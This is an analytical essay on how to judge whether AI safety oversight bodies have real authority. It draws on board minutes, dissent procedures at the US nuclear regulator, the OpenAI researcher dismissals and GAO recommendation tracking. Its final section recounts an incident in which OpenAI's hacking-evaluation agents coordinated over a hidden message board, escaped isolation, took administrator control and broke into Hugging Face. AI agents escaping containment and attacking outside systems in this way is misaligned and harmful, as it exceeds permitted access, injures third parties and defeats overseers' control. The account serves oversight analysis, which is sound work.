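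Even a company with a ceremonial board can claim anticipatory compliance by saying that the board approves everything because the proposals are so good. To be believable, the claim needs evidence written before the review, such as an engineer's note that the team dropped a feature because the board would not accept it. Changes in the board's membership can also provide evidence. If stricter members join, a company that takes the board seriously should have more proposals rejected for a while and then start submitting safer ones. At a company that ignores its board, the new members should make little difference to what developers propose.

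### What minutes show about ordinary boards

An assessor also needs some idea of how often a normal board intervenes. Most research on company boards relies on public events or on what directors tell interviewers. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses the full minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover a year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv read them all and recorded what the board did on each of 2,459 decisions and updates.

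| What the board did | How often |
|---|---|
| Voted against the chief executive's position | 0.9% of decisions |
| Voted only partly in line with it | 1.5% of decisions |
| Asked for more information or a further update | 8% of issues |
| Took an initiative, such as amending a proposal | 8.1% of issues |
| Did at least one of these things | 19.2% of issues |
| Did at least one of these things during a meeting | 63% of meetings |

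The boards opposed the chief executive, wholly or partly, in about 2.5% of decisions. (The abstract of the 2011 working paper gives 3.3%, but in the paper itself that is the share of non-unanimous votes.) The boards had a choice between options in only 1% of decisions. Requests for information ranged from 1% of issues at one company to 21% at another.

Votes can hide disagreement, as disputes over budgets at two companies show. Each board thought its chief executive's proposed budget was far too high. One board demanded large cuts and told the chief executive to write a new budget. The other approved the budget after its chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence. The minutes of the second meeting record the directors' disagreement, which did not affect the outcome, but a table of votes would omit it.

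At another company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. That vote would count as an approval, although he had already made the decision they might have wanted to influence.

These boards were more active than their votes suggest, but the study does not show how much difference that activity made. It counts a request for information as activity even if the directors never received the information, and the minutes leave out conversations between meetings. At least two of the four chief executives who left or were leaving during the study did so under pressure from their boards, though their departures might have looked voluntary from outside. The sample is also small, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. Even so, the figures are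 a reason not to expect a healthy AI safety board to reject a third of what it reviews.

### Weighting interventions by their cost

One of the Israeli boards spent two meetings on the company's policy on cars for employees. The directors looked at who was entitled to a car, which model each rank should get and what other companies did, and wrote a new policy. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach counted this as a major initiative under their definition. Across the sample, the boards rejected all or part of 4.5% of proposals about staff and benefits but only 1% of those about the business itself.

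An oversight body can therefore have a respectable intervention rate without affecting anything management cares about. It may even raise objections mainly to be seen raising them. In the British study, almost 90% of the proposals that began with the main opposition parties' spokespeople had no visible effect on the law. Their sponsors admitted to Russell and colleagues that they had often wanted something else, such as getting information out of a minister or advertising their own policy. Some of these amendments would have made the bill nonsensical if passed. An assessor should therefore count the changes that followed an objection, rather than the objections.

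The assessor should then ask how much each change burdened the overseen party. Suppose two boards each review 20 releases. One asks for new wording in eight system cards, and each rewrite takes a day. The other intervenes once, holding a release for 30 working days until the company runs a missing test. The first board's intervention rate is 40% and the second's is 5%, but the first board's changes took only eight days in total. The second board's hold is much stronger evidence of real authority, because a company that could ignore its board would be unlikely to accept a six-week delay.

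Days of delay are only a rough measure of an intervention's effect, because conditions can also make a company spend money, use computing time or lose customers. Sorting interventions into minor, moderate and major is usually enough. The assessor should judge the effect against plans the company wrote before the review, because a company that wants its board to look powerful could announce an early launch date it never expected to meet and let the board "delay" it.

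Weighting interventions by cost helps the assessor judge how much the company will give up when the body asks. The assessor has to judge separately whether the body's safety decisions were wise, because removing one permission from an AI agent may take an engineer ten minutes and prevent a serious accident, while a long delay may achieve nothing.

### When a lenient overseer leads to more refusals

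*The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a strict overseer can refuse fewer proposals than a lenient one. A politician drafts a reform, an expert authority reports on it, and a legislature decides whether to approve it. In an AI company, the equivalents could be a development team, an advisory group and the board of directors.

The reform is good with probability *e* and otherwise bad. This probability depends on how much effort the politician puts in, and she finds more effort more burdensome. The legislature cannot judge the reform itself, but it knows how the authority tests reforms and sees the result. It approves only if the chance that the reform is good is at least *q*. A friendly authority, which wants the reform to pass, chooses a test that lets some bad reforms through, while an unfriendly one, which wants it to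 fail, chooses a test that rejects some good ones.

The friendly authority would always approve more reforms than the unfriendly one if the politician's effort were fixed, but the politician has less reason to work hard when a bad reform has a good chance of passing anyway. If the friendly authority passes a share μ of bad reforms, extra effort helps only in the remaining 1 − μ of cases, so the politician works until the marginal cost of effort equals 1 − μ. The unfriendly authority passes no bad reforms, so the politician works harder when facing it.

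With *q* = 0.3 and *c*(*e*) = ⅓[¾*e* − ¼ ln(1 − *e*)], one of the cost functions Gerardi and colleagues use as an illustration, their equations give these results.

| Authority | Chance that the reform is good | Chance of approval | Share of approved reforms that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.22 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Truthful | 0.89 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Unfriendly | 0.88 | 0.83 | 100% |

The friendly authority passes about 64% of bad reforms, so the politician makes little effort, and the legislature refuses 28% of the reforms it sees. With the unfriendly authority, the legislature refuses only 17%. The friendly authority would therefore look tougher if judged by refusals, even though 70% of the reforms that pass with its help are bad.

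The result holds only if *q* is fairly low and effort responds strongly to incentives. If effort responds only weakly, more reforms pass under the friendly authority, as one would expect. The row for the unfriendly authority also describes the better of two possible outcomes. In the other, the politician expects harsh treatment and makes less effort, the authority then loses little by being harsh, and only 16% of reforms pass. With either authority, there is also an outcome in which she makes no effort and no reforms pass.

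In the model, the politician chooses her effort before she knows what test the authority will use. Gerardi and colleagues note that if she could see the test first, the friendly authority would lead to the most approved reforms. An AI company that knows the exact tests before it finishes its safety work is closer to this second case. The model isn't based on data, so it can't show how often friendly oversight backfires, but it does show that review can be strict and still have a low refusal rate, even when no proposal is withdrawn.

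### What can be inferred from 20 reviews

An assessor who has counted the interventions still has to decide how much to infer from the count. Suppose a safety body has completed 20 reviews and is one of three kinds. A ceremonial body intervenes in 1% of reviews, perhaps by accident or for show. An active body intervenes in 10%. A feared body is as willing to object as an active one, but intervenes in only 2% because the company anticipates most of its objections. If each review independently has a chance *p* of intervention, the chance of no interventions is (1 − *p*)²⁰, and the chance of exactly one is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹.

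| Interventions in 20 reviews | Ceremonial (*p* = 0.01) | Active (*p* = 0.10) | Feared (*p* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| One | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Two or more | 0.017 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

A ceremonial body is nearly seven times as likely as an active one to have a record with no interventions, so such a record is strong evidence that the body does not regularly change decisions. But a ceremonial body is only 1.2 times as likely as a feared one to have that record, so it hardly helps to tell those two apart. If the assessor initially thought all three types equally likely, the probabilities after 20 reviews with no interventions would be about 51% for ceremonial, 42% for feared and 8% for active. To narrow these down further, the assessor would need early drafts, staff testimony or a second look at what the body approved.

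Two or more interventions are much more informative, because they are about 36 times as likely from an active body as from a ceremonial one. An assessor who initially considered both types equally likely would now put the chance that the body is ceremonial at about 2%.

These results depend on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured for AI safety bodies. If a ceremonial body raised minor objections in 5% of reviews to look busy, its chance of two or more interventions would rise from 0.017 to 0.26. An active body would then be only 2.3 times as likely to produce such a record as a ceremonial one, so the count should exclude trivial interventions. An active body that oversees an unusually careful company might also intervene in only 2% of reviews, even if nobody fears the body. Reviews are not always independent, either. If a board objects to the same flaw in two products, the second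 objection adds little evidence.

The assumed rates must also cover the same grades of intervention as the count. If a board voted wholly or partly against its chief executive as often as the Israeli boards did, it would have about a 60% chance of making 20 decisions in a row without such a vote, so an assessor should infer little from that record. The same boards intervened in some way, even if only to ask for more information, on 19.2% of issues. At that rate, the chance of 20 issues in a row without a question, an amendment or an opposing vote is about 1.4%.

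## Records of dissent and what happens to dissenters

An intervention usually begins when somebody objects, so an assessor should find out whether people feel able to object and how the company treats those who do. The objector may be a member of the oversight body or an employee whose warning ought to reach it. A board whose members argue freely can still miss a problem if engineers keep quiet about it.

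### What counts as a record of dissent

If there is no record of dissent, people may have agreed, followed a custom of settling disagreements privately, or been afraid to object.

| Record | If people agreed | If consensus is the custom | If people were afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split votes | Members supported the proposal | The chair settles differences before the vote | Members expect to lose their seats |
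| Minority opinions | The majority's reasons satisfied everyone | The body always issues one joint opinion | Members do not want their names on an objection |
| Written refusals to approve a document | Reviewers had no objections left | Colleagues settle disputes in conversation | Reviewers expect poor appraisals |
| Questions in minutes | The papers had answered them | Members ask before the meeting | Members expect management to resent questions |
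| Resignations with reasons | Nobody left over a decision | People leave quietly out of courtesy | Leavers worry about references or lawsuits |

The record alone rarely shows which explanation is right. Interviews, anonymous surveys and comparisons between different records of the same decision help. For example, minutes that show no questions are unreliable if members' emails from the same week are full of them.

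### Directors who vote against management

Split votes are the easiest kind of dissent to count. Since 2004, China has required listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected every proposal up to 2012 on which at least one of these directors voted against or abstained, and found 859 of them, at 609 board meetings. Dissent occurred at only about 0.6% of all meetings, and 5.9% of independent directors dissented at least once.

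At that rate, a board would have an 89% chance of holding 20 meetings in a row without any dissent. Reviews of advanced AI models are probably more contentious than ordinary board business, but a short run of unanimous votes is still weak evidence that members are afraid to dissent.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain who dissented. Directors in their first three-year term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second term, which by law was their last. First-term directors had more reason to please management, because they could still be reappointed. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders dissented less, as did those who ran other companies, and lawyers dissented most. An assessor of an AI oversight body should therefore find out whether its members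 can serve another term, who decides that, and any ties they had to the company's executives before they joined.

Directors who dissented were less likely to stay on the board where they objected. Dissenters left before their term ended 10.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other directors, and companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of the rest. Jiang and colleagues could not prove that dissent caused the early departures. But dissenters who sat on several boards left their other boards no faster than their colleagues did, so they were probably not just retiring from board work.

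Dissent also brought some benefits. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues who had not dissented. They were less likely to face penalties when regulators punished their company. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a later study of Chinese boards, found that directors voted against management more often after a regulator penalised someone in their network of fellow directors for negligence, which suggests that the lower risk of penalties matters to them.

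The evidence on careers is mixed. In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) studied the published opinions of Chinese independent directors. They found that investors valued directors who had objected, but that these directors tended to lose more directorships and got no long-term reward, possibly because companies prefer lenient monitors. A safety researcher with only a handful of possible employers may be in an even weaker position.

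Of the proposals that drew a dissenting vote, 92% still passed. The objections had more effect outside the boardroom. Press coverage jumped, share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average, banks lent the companies less, and the securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. These reactions depended on companies having to publish the votes. If a member of an AI company's safety board objects in private, investors and regulators cannot react.

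### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear power plants, has a formal procedure for employees who disagree with its decisions. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, describes its two main parts, non-concurrence and the differing professional opinion. A dispute can go through these steps:

1. The employee tries to settle the matter informally with colleagues and managers.
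2. If the disputed document is still a draft and the employee is helping to write or review it, the employee can refuse to concur and explain why on a form. Managers reply if the employee asks them to, and the form stays with the document as it goes up the approval chain, according to the NRC.
3. If the agency has already adopted the position, or the reply to a non-concurrence is unsatisfactory, the employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of knowledgeable colleagues, normally three, reviews it and makes recommendations to a senior manager, who decides.
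4. The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, and can ask the agency to publish the case.

Under the NRC's directive, employees can also take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress, whether or not they file a differing professional opinion. In 2018 the procedure for these opinions allowed a manager with a "compelling reason" to sign a disputed document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection. Harrison recommended requiring the manager to at least coordinate with the head of the enforcement office first.

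Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its Differing Views Program about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences have typically taken 59 business days. The target for differing professional opinions was 135 business days, which the agency did not always meet. In March 2026 the NRC cut the targets to 11–15 and 11–21 business days, respectively, and began to screen each objection for its importance to safety. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days.

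A quick reply is more useful to someone trying to influence a pending decision, but even the longest target, about four weeks, gives a panel little time to work through a hard technical dispute. The changes were also part of a push by Congress and the White House to speed up licensing. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that reviews would be as thorough as before. An outsider could test that claim by comparing the panels' reports from before and after the changes.

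It is harder to find out how often these objections change a decision. Harrison recommended that the NRC start tracking which cases had made a positive difference. He had collected more than 400 complaints about the procedure. Employees who had filed objections mostly complained that it was ineffective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained that it was inefficient. The agency's tracking data could confirm the complaints about delay but did not cover the others.

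Harrison's interviewees also widely agreed that, in theory, the NRC would keep the procedure even if it never changed a decision, because the agency values giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. That is a respectable reason, but it means a dissent procedure can be well run and still have no effect on decisions. An assessor should not give an AI company much credit for having one until there is evidence that objections have changed something.

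### Evidence of reprisal

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of NRC employees who had formally objected. Three quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought their managers had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

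These figures record what people believed, and few people file objections. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) used the percentages in a similar survey to calculate that about nine respondents in 2013 had filed differing professional opinions, and perhaps only one in 2016. Lochbaum was a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

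The NRC's enforcement office wrote a study of reprisal, which the agency released with redactions in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study describes an audit in which the inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings right after a non-concurrence, but could not show that their objections were the cause.

Surveys of the whole workforce avoid the problem of small numbers. The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. In 2015 about 15% would not have used the dissent procedures, and 82% of those, or about 12% of all employees, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. One in five had heard of someone who experienced a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view. Yet the enforcement office could find only about five reports of reprisal in three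 years. Many employees may have heard about the same case, but a company can't show that its staff feel safe by pointing to a low number of formal complaints.

The NRC's enforcement office found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled work environment". Lochbaum argued that they did, because the agency's own definition of a chilling effect covers the perception that speaking up will lead to reprisal. For an oversight body, that perception may matter as much as actual reprisal, because engineers who expect punishment will keep quiet whether or not they are right.

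The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shut until 2004, partly because the owner had not done enough to restore its safety culture. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) notes that 70% of the plant's workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% of the NRC's own staff were willing to use its dissent procedures. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose. Still, if about 30% of an AI company's safety staff said they would not raise a concern, an assessor could use the plant as a rough benchmark and point out that a regulator has treated similar reluctance as serious.

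### The engineers' concerns about Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how a serious concern can fail to reach the people making the decision. A piece of foam struck the shuttle's left wing during its launch in January 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, NASA engineers wanted pictures of the wing to assess the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

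The Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Members of the team that assessed the damage told investigators they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed the point. Anyone who read only the records of the managers' meetings would probably have underestimated the engineers' concern. An assessor should therefore look for requests that managers turned down, as well as formal objections, and ask who had the burden of proof.

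NASA later gave its staff more ways to object. Harrison's comparison of dissent procedures at several organisations lists an ombudsman at NASA and an option to submit differing views anonymously.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The press first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

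The three say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot see. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI allowed him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. He said he removed company secrets before sharing it. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

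On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model, and OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

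The researchers told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak said the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unapproved channels, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

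OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

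The NRC's study of reprisal contains a useful test for such cases. To justify an investigation, an employee must offer facts indicating that:

- the employee raised a concern
- the employer then took action against the employee
- the people responsible for that action knew about the concern
- the concern was at least part of the reason.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers, and they have given a detailed account of raising concerns. Some senior people probably knew about these concerns, since Balesni had posted a link to a similar proposal by Greenblatt in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. The public record does not show who decided on the dismissals or what those people knew. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals, and there is not enough public evidence to determine which side is right.

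An outsider therefore cannot conclude either that OpenAI punished dissent or that the researchers mishandled information. Both could be true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. The best check would be to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work or dealt with outside researchers in the same way. Someone independent would need to read the investigation file to do that.

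OpenAI has given no specific public reasons for the dismissals, which makes it hard for the remaining staff to know what is safe to do. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, so an anonymous survey of staff would be better evidence. The researchers addressed their letter about the dismissals to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. If those groups obtain the file and publish what they find, that will be a sign of real authority.

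### What the law requires on internal reporting

California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The channel is for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law also protects these employees, but not outside evaluators, from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with it.

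The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its safety and security chapter to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, not retaliating against workers who report serious risks to the authorities, and finding through anonymous surveys that staff are comfortable raising concerns.

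SB-53's monthly updates could be useful evidence because they create a dated record of how the company responded. But an engineer outside the safety team may not count as a covered employee under the law. An assessor should ask which staff can use the company's channel and how many have done so.

### Four measures of dissent

Suppose an AI company's safety board completes 20 reviews in a year. Five people file eight written dissents between them. Managers answer six of these in writing, and two change the outcome. Two years later, three of the five dissenters still work at the company, as do 12 of the 15 colleagues who took part in the same reviews without dissenting.

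| Measure | Result | How a company could stage it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissents per review | 0.4 | Encourage objections on minor points | How serious the objections were, and how many people made them |
| Share answered in writing | 75% | Send a standard reply after the launch | Whether the reply came before the decision and dealt with the evidence |
| Share that changed the outcome | 25% | Credit a dissent with a change already planned | Drafts and plans written before the dissent |
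| Dissenters still employed after two years | 60%, against 80% of colleagues | Keep dissenters on but exclude them from important work | Duties, ratings, promotions and access to later reviews |

There is no ideal number of dissents per review. The people Harrison interviewed agreed that the number of cases at the NRC could rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so he did not treat it as a measure of effectiveness. More objections might mean that staff trust the procedure or that the company's proposals are getting worse. The number is most useful alongside an anonymous survey asking staff whether they would feel safe objecting. If most say they would, a low number of dissents is more likely to reflect agreement.

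Written answers matter more when the company has to justify rejecting an objection. Harrison notes that a manager at the US Food and Drug Administration who decides against a recommendation in such a dispute must write a memo explaining why. An assessor can then judge whether the explanation addresses the objection. A company could reply politely to every dissent without changing anything, so the assessor should always report the share of dissents answered alongside the share that changed the outcome.

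The share of dissents that change the outcome will often be low even where dissent is worthwhile. In the Chinese study, only 8% of contested proposals failed to pass, so 25% would be high by that standard. The comparison is rough because a safety dissent may lead to an extra test or a new condition without stopping the project.

The figure for dissenters' careers needs the most caution because the numbers are so small. In the example, two of the five dissenters left, as did three of the other 15 people. If leaving had nothing to do with dissent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least two of the five people who left would be dissenters. If four dissenters and only one other person had left, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance alone would be about 0.5%. The assessor would then have good reason to ask for the individual files, though people may also leave because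 they have lost confidence in the company.

Publishing these figures could identify the people involved. The NRC gave this reason for redacting its survey results on employees who had filed objections. Lochbaum obtained an unredacted page and argued that it identified nobody. A company can reduce the risk by combining several years' figures, or by letting an independent reviewer see the individual cases and publish only the conclusions.

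## Whether findings lead to remediation

A review or a successful objection often ends in a finding, a written statement that something is wrong and needs to change. A company can accept every finding and still leave most of the problems unfixed, so an assessor needs a record of what the company did about each one.

### A ledger of findings

The simplest record is a ledger with one row for each finding. The oversight body should keep it, because a company that holds the only copy can merge, reword or drop rows. Outsiders can build a rougher version from published audits, system cards and incident reports. The three rows below come from an imaginary AI company.

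| Found | Finding | Severity | Owner | Due | Declared fixed | Verified by | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The company deletes test logs after a week | Minor | Head of testing | 12 February | 3 February | Internal audit, 20 February | No |
| 12 January | Engineers can switch off a safety monitor without approval | Serious | Head of security | 26 January | 25 January | Nobody yet | Unknown |
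| 2 March | A model went to customers without a required test | Serious | Head of releases | 16 March | 14 March | Outside evaluator, 1 April | Yes, 9 June |

The company met all three deadlines, but only the first row describes a repair that somebody else checked and that has lasted. The failure in the third row happened again in June. This recurrence belongs in the same row, because a new row would make one failed repair look like a closed finding and an unrelated new one.

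Reviewers should set a finding's severity when they record it, before anyone knows how expensive the fix will be. Each finding should belong to one person with the authority and budget to fix it, since teams that share a finding can each leave it to the others.

Verified closure means counting a finding as fixed only after someone other than the party that fixed it has checked. The checker should try to reproduce the original problem. For the second row, the checker would ask an engineer to try to switch off the monitor without approval and see whether it stays on. A note from the security team saying the work is complete would not be enough.

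### One ledger, three closure rates

Suppose the full ledger has 20 findings. The company says it has closed 14. An independent reviewer has verified nine of those closures, but three of the nine problems have since recurred.

| What the assessor counts | Findings | Share of all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared closed by the company | 14 | 70% |
| Verified by someone else | 9 | 45% |
| Verified and still holding | 6 | 30% |

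The company could truthfully publish the 70% figure. The 30% figure may be too low, because the five unchecked repairs could be sound. If all five are, the company has fixed 11 problems, or 55%. If they fail as often as the checked repairs did, it has fixed about nine, or 47%. An assessor should report the range and press for the missing checks.

An outsider who can't check every repair can ask to test a random sample. If seven of the 14 declared repairs had failed, a sample of five would miss all seven only 1% of the time. If two had failed, it would miss both about 40% of the time. A clean sample is good evidence against widespread failure, but it could easily miss one or two bad repairs. The assessor has to choose the sample, because a company would naturally offer its best work.

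The age of open findings shows whether the company is putting off the rest. Suppose the six findings it lists as open are 20, 45, 90, 200, 310 and 400 days old, with a median of 145 days. The other eight, which are unverified or have come back, are 150, 180, 210, 220, 240, 260, 280 and 330 days old. Counting those as open too raises the median to 215 days.

The median age can also fall without anyone fixing anything. If reviewers added four new findings, each five days old, to the company's list of six, the median would drop from 145 days to about 33. It is safer to report the age of the oldest serious finding as well.

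### Why easy requests raise the closure rate

Suppose reviewers make ten easy requests, such as adding a paragraph to a system card, and ten hard ones, such as rebuilding the environment where the company tests its models. The company fulfils nine of the easy requests and two of the hard ones, so its closure rate is 55%. The next year the reviewers make 20 easy requests and no hard ones. The company fulfils 18, and its closure rate rises to 90%, even though it fulfils the same share of easy requests as before and no longer makes any difficult repairs.

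Reviewers may come to favor findings that are easy to fix, without intending to deceive anyone. An outside evaluator may want the company to invite it back, and an internal group's managers may judge it by how many findings it closes. Learning to ask for changes the company can actually make is good practice, but it also leads reviewers toward easy fixes, which some serious risks don't have.

An assessor can compare the mix of severe and minor findings from year to year, and look in the reviewers' working notes for problems that never became findings. If the closure rate rose while serious findings disappeared, the assessor should ask whether the systems became safer or the reviewers became less demanding.

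### How established overseers count

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has long published how many of its recommendations agencies carry out. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report*, agencies had implemented 77% of its 2020 recommendations by the end of fiscal year 2025, just short of its 80% target.

GAO staff must verify and document what an agency did in response to a recommendation, for example by obtaining records, searching agency databases or asking the agency's inspector general. A senior executive and a central quality office then review each recommendation that staff want to mark as implemented. Partial repairs don't count as implementation. This process is close to verified closure, although it does not necessarily reveal whether a problem later came back.

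The headline rate was 77%, 76%, 77%, 75% and 70% in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, then rose to 77% in 2025, when GAO changed the measure to give agencies five years to act instead of four. The 2024 and 2025 rates therefore cover the same batch of 2020 recommendations, one year apart. The rise shows that agencies kept working on old recommendations, but it doesn't measure whether they had become more responsive to new ones. GAO disclosed the change and explained that problems had become more complex and took longer to fix. An AI company that lengthens its deadlines should also disclose and explain the change, and publish the rates under both the old and new deadlines for at least a year.

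A good overall rate can also hide inaction on the findings that matter most. GAO marks some open recommendations as priorities for the head of an agency. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) reports that NASA had carried out 72% of GAO's recommendations on the five-year measure, but had made no progress on the three priorities GAO gave it in 2025. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for Veterans Affairs shows a similar pattern, as do its updates for Defense and Homeland Security.

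| Agency | Priority recommendations in 2025 | Implemented by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 79 | 17 |
| Homeland Security | 39 | 5 |
| Veterans Affairs | 29 | 2 |
| NASA | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 24 (16%) |

The 16% is not directly comparable with the 77%. It covers about one year instead of five, and GAO chooses priorities from recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out, so the list leaves out those that were resolved quickly. The comparison is still a good reason to ask an AI company for separate closure rates for serious and minor findings.

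Findings can also leave a list without being fixed. The Defense Department's list shrank from 79 priorities to 53, but the department had implemented only 17. GAO removed the priority label from another 16 and added seven new priorities. GAO may have had good reasons for each removal, but a ledger should record downgraded and withdrawn findings separately from fixed ones.

Some findings stay open for years. GAO also makes suggestions to Congress, and according to MeriTalk, only 123 of the 277 still open had been waiting five years or less, so more than half had been waiting longer. Congress does not answer to GAO, so GAO can publish its suggestions and send reminders but cannot compel Congress to act. Many outside evaluators of AI models are in the same position.

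The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, also has to persuade others to act on its recommendations. It records whether each recommendation is open or closed and, separately, whether it considers the response acceptable. It can close a recommendation as "unacceptable" when the recipient has refused to act and further letters seem pointless. Most company trackers have only "open" and "closed", so an abandoned finding can get the same label as a fixed one. An AI oversight body could easily copy the board's distinction.

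### Findings that nobody escalates

Bank supervisors have much more power than GAO, but they do not always use it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank. It concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

Detecting the problems was not enough, because the bank could leave a finding open without facing consequences worse than the trouble of fixing it. Another finding about the same weakness would not have changed that. Escalation means the consequences grow with each missed deadline. In an AI company, a serious finding might go to the board after the first missed deadline. After a second, the company might have to stop the activity in question until someone verifies the fix.

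An assessor should look for findings that the company did not fix by the deadline and check what the oversight body did next. If the body extended the deadline every time, the company has probably learned that deadlines are optional. Extensions can be reasonable when a fix proves harder than expected, but the body should record its reasons and require some protection in the meantime.

### The Hugging Face incident as a remediation record

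OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it handled the warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR carried out the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

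Readers can use the chronology in the technical report OpenAI published in August to separate what people at the company knew at each stage from what the investigation established afterwards.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What the investigation found later |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents had been posting messages since 12 May |
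| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents, which were using a shared software service to exchange messages and move through the network | Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before |
| 4–5 July | The service crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Heavy activity by the agents had caused the crash |
| 7 July | Responders had blocked the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed | Other flaws remained, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July |
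| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not detected the attack | Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stop the tests, and they then found the link to Hugging Face | Agents had regained administrator access to the service on 13 July |

On 27 June the on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". At that point the attack was still two weeks away, and the staff apparently did not know that the agents had administrator access. They were also watching a test of hacking ability, in which suspicious activity is normal. But they did know that agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages and using a shared service to get around the network. They could have recorded that as a serious finding the same day, without predicting what would follow.

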